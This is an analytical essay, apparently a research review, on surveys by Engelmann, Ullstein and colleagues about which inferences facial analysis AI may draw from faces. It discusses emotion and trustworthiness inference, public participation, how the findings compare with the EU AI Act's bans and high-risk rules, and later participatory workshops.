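The worst case is unrealistic, since participants gave quite different reasons for glasses and for trustworthiness. A less extreme version of the check divides t by √(1 + 7r), where r is the correlation between answers from the same person. Japan's result on harm is probably sound, because it would lose significance only if r were above about 0.85, which is implausible. Argentina's would lose significance at about 0.25, and r could easily be that high. The team could avoid the problem by counting how many of each person's eight answers mention harm and comparing those totals between the scenarios.

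## The case for public participation in AI governance

The team wants its surveys to influence who decides what AI may infer from faces. Engelmann and colleagues make the case most fully in the first study.

A picture of a face can be interpreted in many ways, and choosing which interpretations software should report is a value judgment. Statistical methods can help make a gender classifier equally accurate for different groups, but they cannot settle whether software should classify people by gender at all. Companies and research institutes currently make such choices under little pressure to justify them. Other researchers have proposed standard documentation, such as "datasheets" that explain a dataset's purpose and origins, but developers are not required to use it.

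Engelmann and colleagues do not expect ethics principles to solve the problem, because words like "transparency", "justice" and "responsibility" are so open to interpretation that a company can claim to honor them without changing its products. The principles also overlook context, such as the difference between showing someone an advertisement and rejecting their job application. The team concludes that where powerful organizations are not accountable to anyone, democratic principle entitles ordinary people to at least a say in what software may infer from pictures, including their own. It sees public input as a complement to expert analysis and a way to notice when social norms change.

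The claim about value judgments holds even for glasses. Whether someone wears them is a matter of fact, but whether an employer's software should record it is a value judgment. A lack of accountability is not enough to justify public participation, because courts, regulators or legislators could also hold companies to account. Participation has a distinct advantage only if ordinary people contribute something that these institutions would miss. Some participants made useful distinctions: one noted that skin color does not necessarily reveal race, and another would allow skin color to be used in hiring only to ensure a diverse workplace. Experts could have thought of these points, but they would have to ask the public to find out how many people share them.

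### The "no common sense" argument

Ullstein and colleagues report that participants disagreed widely about inferences from faces, within countries as well as between them. They conclude that no "common sense" facial classification matches a shared human intuition. This is their reply to developers, who often defend facial analysis AI by arguing that software may form impressions from faces because people do so all the time.

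This reply does not distinguish between people forming the same impression of a face and people agreeing that software should be allowed to form it. The surveys measured only the second kind of agreement, and participants saw no portraits. Two people could both think a man in a photo looks trustworthy and still disagree about whether an employer's software should score him. To find out whether people share impressions, researchers would have to show participants in every country the same portraits and compare their answers.

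The argument does succeed against developers who think shared impressions of faces justify software that judges people by their faces. Many participants knew that people make such judgments and still objected to software that does so. Agreement would not prove the impressions accurate either, since people can share a stereotype.

For some inferences, however, the surveys suggest more agreement than the slogan implies. In their study of AI-competent people, Ullstein and colleagues wrote that a lack of cross-cultural differences could be evidence of universal ethical views about facial inferences. In the later survey, participants in all four countries opposed, on average, inferring intelligence and trustworthiness from faces. Four online samples cannot establish that a view is universal, but these results are consistent with a widely shared view that software should not judge character from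 a portrait.

### When the public accepts what scientists doubt

Emotion expression is the most difficult case for the team because participants in the four-country survey leaned toward accepting an inference that Ullstein and colleagues write lacks validity in every context. Mean ratings for inferring emotions from faces were 3.3 in advertising and 3.7 in hiring. Many commercial tools rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that six basic emotions have characteristic facial expressions. But expressions vary with culture and situation, so a tool that equates a smile with happiness can easily be wrong.

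Ullstein and colleagues suggest that favorable answers could reflect companies' rhetoric about the benefits of facial analysis AI. They did not measure what participants had heard from companies, so they could not test this explanation. Everyday experience is at least as plausible an explanation. In the first survey, about two thirds of the justifications participants gave for accepting this inference were that AI can make it, and one participant reasoned that "humans do it all the time".

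The wording may also have contributed. "Emotion expression" can mean a visible smile or the feeling behind it, and accepting that software can detect a smile is not a scientific mistake. The wording can only be part of the explanation, because Engelmann and colleagues found that most participants in the first survey believed expressions indicate feelings.

The team appears to treat these answers inconsistently. It cites opposition to inferences of intelligence and trustworthiness as support for a ban or restrictions, but suspects that favorable answers result from marketing. If scientific validity determines which opinions count, it is unclear what the opinions add.

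One reply is that people should be able to learn more before anyone relies on their opinions. Ullstein and colleagues point out that many ratings were close to the neutral 4 and describe the answers as spontaneous reactions. They call for a public debate in which people hear about the scientific objections and the risks, and they propose repeating the survey with more information, including critical accounts. This is reasonable, but the outcome would depend largely on who selects the information. Organizers who present only objections will probably produce opposition. A fair debate would include the best evidence from developers, and the organizers would have to accept the result even if they disliked it.

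In their other reply, Ullstein and colleagues propose a standard for justified inferences. A facial inference should first have "reasonable epistemic validity", meaning adequate evidence that a face shows the attribute, and scientists should agree on the quality of this evidence. The team does not specify how much agreement is enough, and acknowledges that researchers keep publishing studies that claim to find valid first impressions, although most experts reject them.

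These replies are consistent if scientists decide whether the evidence supports an inference and the public decides whether its use is acceptable. Public approval then could not justify inferring emotions, but public opposition could still rule out inferring skin color in hiring. The team does not put its position this way, but doing so would give it a reason to treat favorable and unfavorable opinions differently. This division of roles also limits what participation can contribute. If a portrait provides no good evidence of intelligence, the inference is unjustified whatever the public thinks, and a survey can only show that a ban would be popular.

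A test of validity also has to specify what the software is meant to measure. Otherwise, a company could call a model of strangers' impressions a valid measure of "perceived trustworthiness" and still use it to reject applicants. Ullstein and colleagues worry that such systems keep society "trapped in a cycle of stereotypes". The standard would have to require evidence about the attribute that matters for the decision, which for an employer is whether the applicant is actually trustworthy.

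### Majorities and power

Majority approval does not make a practice right, especially when a minority bears the harm. Software that recognizes only two genders will misclassify many people who are neither male nor female. In the first survey, 0.4% of the 3,745 participants selected "other" as their gender, about 15 people, too few for their objections to have much effect on an average. Engelmann and colleagues can answer that they never proposed to settle ethics by vote, and that participants' written justifications preserve minority concerns that the ratings hide, but a survey does not oblige a company to act on those concerns.

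Critics of participatory AI, which involves affected people in designing or governing AI, have made a related objection about power. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They warn of "participation-washing", in which organizations involve people to make a system look legitimate without giving them real influence. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) likewise caution that participation is not automatically beneficial and that powerful organizations can co-opt it.

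By these standards, the three surveys are consultation. The researchers chose the scenarios and the eight inferences, and participants could not change or stop a real product. In their 2023 policy paper, Ullstein and colleagues concede that they were "only" consulting citizens, but defend surveys as a relatively simple way to give policymakers quick access to opinions from several parts of the world. That is a fair defense of surveys as research, but it does not address the team's original concern about organizations that answer to nobody.

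Government consultations do not guarantee the public influence either. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and two of them directly concern facial analysis AI.

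Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban covers job applicants. Under the Act, detecting an obvious smile or frown is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The survey item on "emotion expression" did not distinguish between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion from it.

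Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as measurements of a face, to infer a person's race, religion, philosophical convictions, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban does not cover labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorizing biometric data in law enforcement. The Act also exempts features that are a minor part of another service, such as filters for trying on products in an online shop.

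Neither ban names intelligence or trustworthiness, the two inferences that participants opposed most. Other parts of Article 5 mention personality, but only in connection with social scoring and predicting crime. The Act classifies AI for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk, so an employer's software that scores applicants' trustworthiness would instead fall under the rules for high-risk systems. The table compares these rules with the mean ratings from the four-country survey, where higher numbers mean more opposition.

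| Inference | Mean rating in hiring | Treatment in hiring under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 4.9 | High-risk; not named in either ban |
| Trustworthy | 4.8 | High-risk; not named in either ban |
| Skin color | 4.1 | High-risk; banned if used to infer race |
| Emotion expression | 3.7 | Banned if used to infer emotions, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Wearing glasses | 3.5 | High-risk as part of recruitment software |

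The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check training data, allow human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy, among other duties. The accuracy requirement may do little to stop character inferences if developers measure accuracy against strangers' impressions. The recruitment rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the original date may not reflect employers' current duties.

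People have even less protection in advertising. The ban on emotion recognition does not apply there, although the technology counts as high-risk. Software that inferred trustworthiness to choose product advertisements would probably not be high-risk, because trustworthiness is not a sensitive or protected attribute. The company would mainly have to tell people that it was categorizing them.

Ullstein and colleagues write that their results "support recent policy developments". This is broadly true, because participants were more critical of several inferences in hiring, and the EU AI Act regulates hiring more strictly than advertising. But the specific bans do not match participants' priorities. Legislators banned inferring emotions at work, which participants on average leaned toward accepting, and left character inferences under the high-risk rules. The survey results support extending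 the bans more than they support the current bans.

The researchers also criticize the Act for banning emotion recognition only in some settings, even though its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) acknowledge "serious concerns" about the technology's scientific basis. They attribute the compromise to the power of interest groups. Lobbying may have played a part, but the Act's stated reason for singling out work and education is that people there have less power than the organizations that judge them. This imbalance explains why these settings need special protection, but not why an unreliable inference should be acceptable elsewhere.

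### The 2023 policy paper

Ullstein and colleagues had tried to bring their findings to legislators before the Act was final. They wrote their policy paper shortly before the European Parliament's vote in June 2023, when members were considering broader bans than those in the final law. The proposed ban on emotion recognition also covered law enforcement and border management. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, preferred to require that people be told when they encounter such systems.

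Ullstein and colleagues argued that their research supported the Parliament's amendments. They reported that most participants in the first two studies rejected inferences of sensitive attributes and emotion expression in high-risk uses. The published counts from the first study contradict this for emotion expression. Of the 3,328 justifications the team analyzed for this inference, 763 came from participants who disagreed with it. Even if all 763 had come from the hiring scenario, they would make up only 45% of its 1,695 justifications. The same calculation, which is in neither paper, gives at most 49% for gender. Disagreement could have been a majority only for skin color.

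The paper is more convincing on why European legislators should care about opinions from elsewhere. Companies around the world develop and sell facial analysis AI, and people in other countries may already have experienced harms that Europeans have not. The researchers acknowledge that they did not develop their research question with policymakers, and they note that building such relationships takes time that many researchers lack. They credit civil society organizations with leading the early criticism of the draft law.

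### From surveys to public dialogues

The team then asked policymakers what they wanted to know. In *Mapping policymakers' and laypeople's perceptions of genAI and FPT*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags (2024) report two surveys from late 2023 on generative AI and "facial processing technologies", which include facial recognition and facial analysis AI. They invited 652 policymakers and experts, and 61 answered, only three of whom worked at the European Parliament. Among all respondents, 84% thought that citizen participation strengthens democratic institutions, and 70% thought they might learn from the public's opinions. People who value participation were probably more likely to reply, and even they may not act on the results.

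The other survey covered 1,070 English-speaking laypeople from twelve countries. When asked who should establish measures to make these technologies safe, they placed the most trust in international institutions run by experts. People can want a voice and still want experts to write the rules, but this result counts against the assumption that the public wants to take over from experts. Participants were less excited and more nervous about the technology at the end of the survey than at the beginning, especially those who had answered questions about facial processing. Reading about uses and trade-offs may have changed their attitudes, although the questions themselves could have made them think of risks.

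The next project, the Global AI Dialogues, came closer to the informed debate that the team had called for. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) describes one-day workshops held between July and December 2024 with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. The organizers mixed participants by gender, age and knowledge of AI, and sent them expert-checked material beforehand. Participants heard short talks and tried out the technology, then worked in groups, mostly of four to seven people. A group discussing facial processing might consider what would happen if the police adopted it. Each group mapped the consequences, voted on the most important ones, described a desirable future and worked backward to the measures needed to reach it.

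After the workshops, 75% to 100% of participants in the facial processing groups, depending on the country, thought the technology could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. Across all countries, 96% wanted legally binding rules, sometimes combined with voluntary measures. Participants recognized risks such as inaccurate results, discrimination and loss of privacy, but hopes for public safety and convenience dominated.

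Informed debate therefore did not lead to general rejection, which suggests that people who learn about the risks may ask for strict conditions instead of a ban. If so, the team cannot assume that a better-informed public would share its view of emotion recognition. The workshops did not directly test this, because the groups discussed broader uses such as policing and corporate surveillance, and there was no comparison group of people who received no information.

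Workshop participants could propose their own measures, which gave them more influence over the discussion than survey participants had, but they had no power over a real decision. A 2026 paper by Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues, listed by the Technical University of Munich, addresses this gap by proposing "PaFRIA", a participatory fundamental rights impact assessment aligned with the EU AI Act. Such an assessment examines how a system could affect people's rights before an organization uses it. The Act requires one from public bodies, private providers of public services and some financial firms that use high-risk AI, which could give affected people a say in actual decisions. Most private employers fall outside this requirement, so the company in the team's hiring scenario would probably not have to carry out an assessment.
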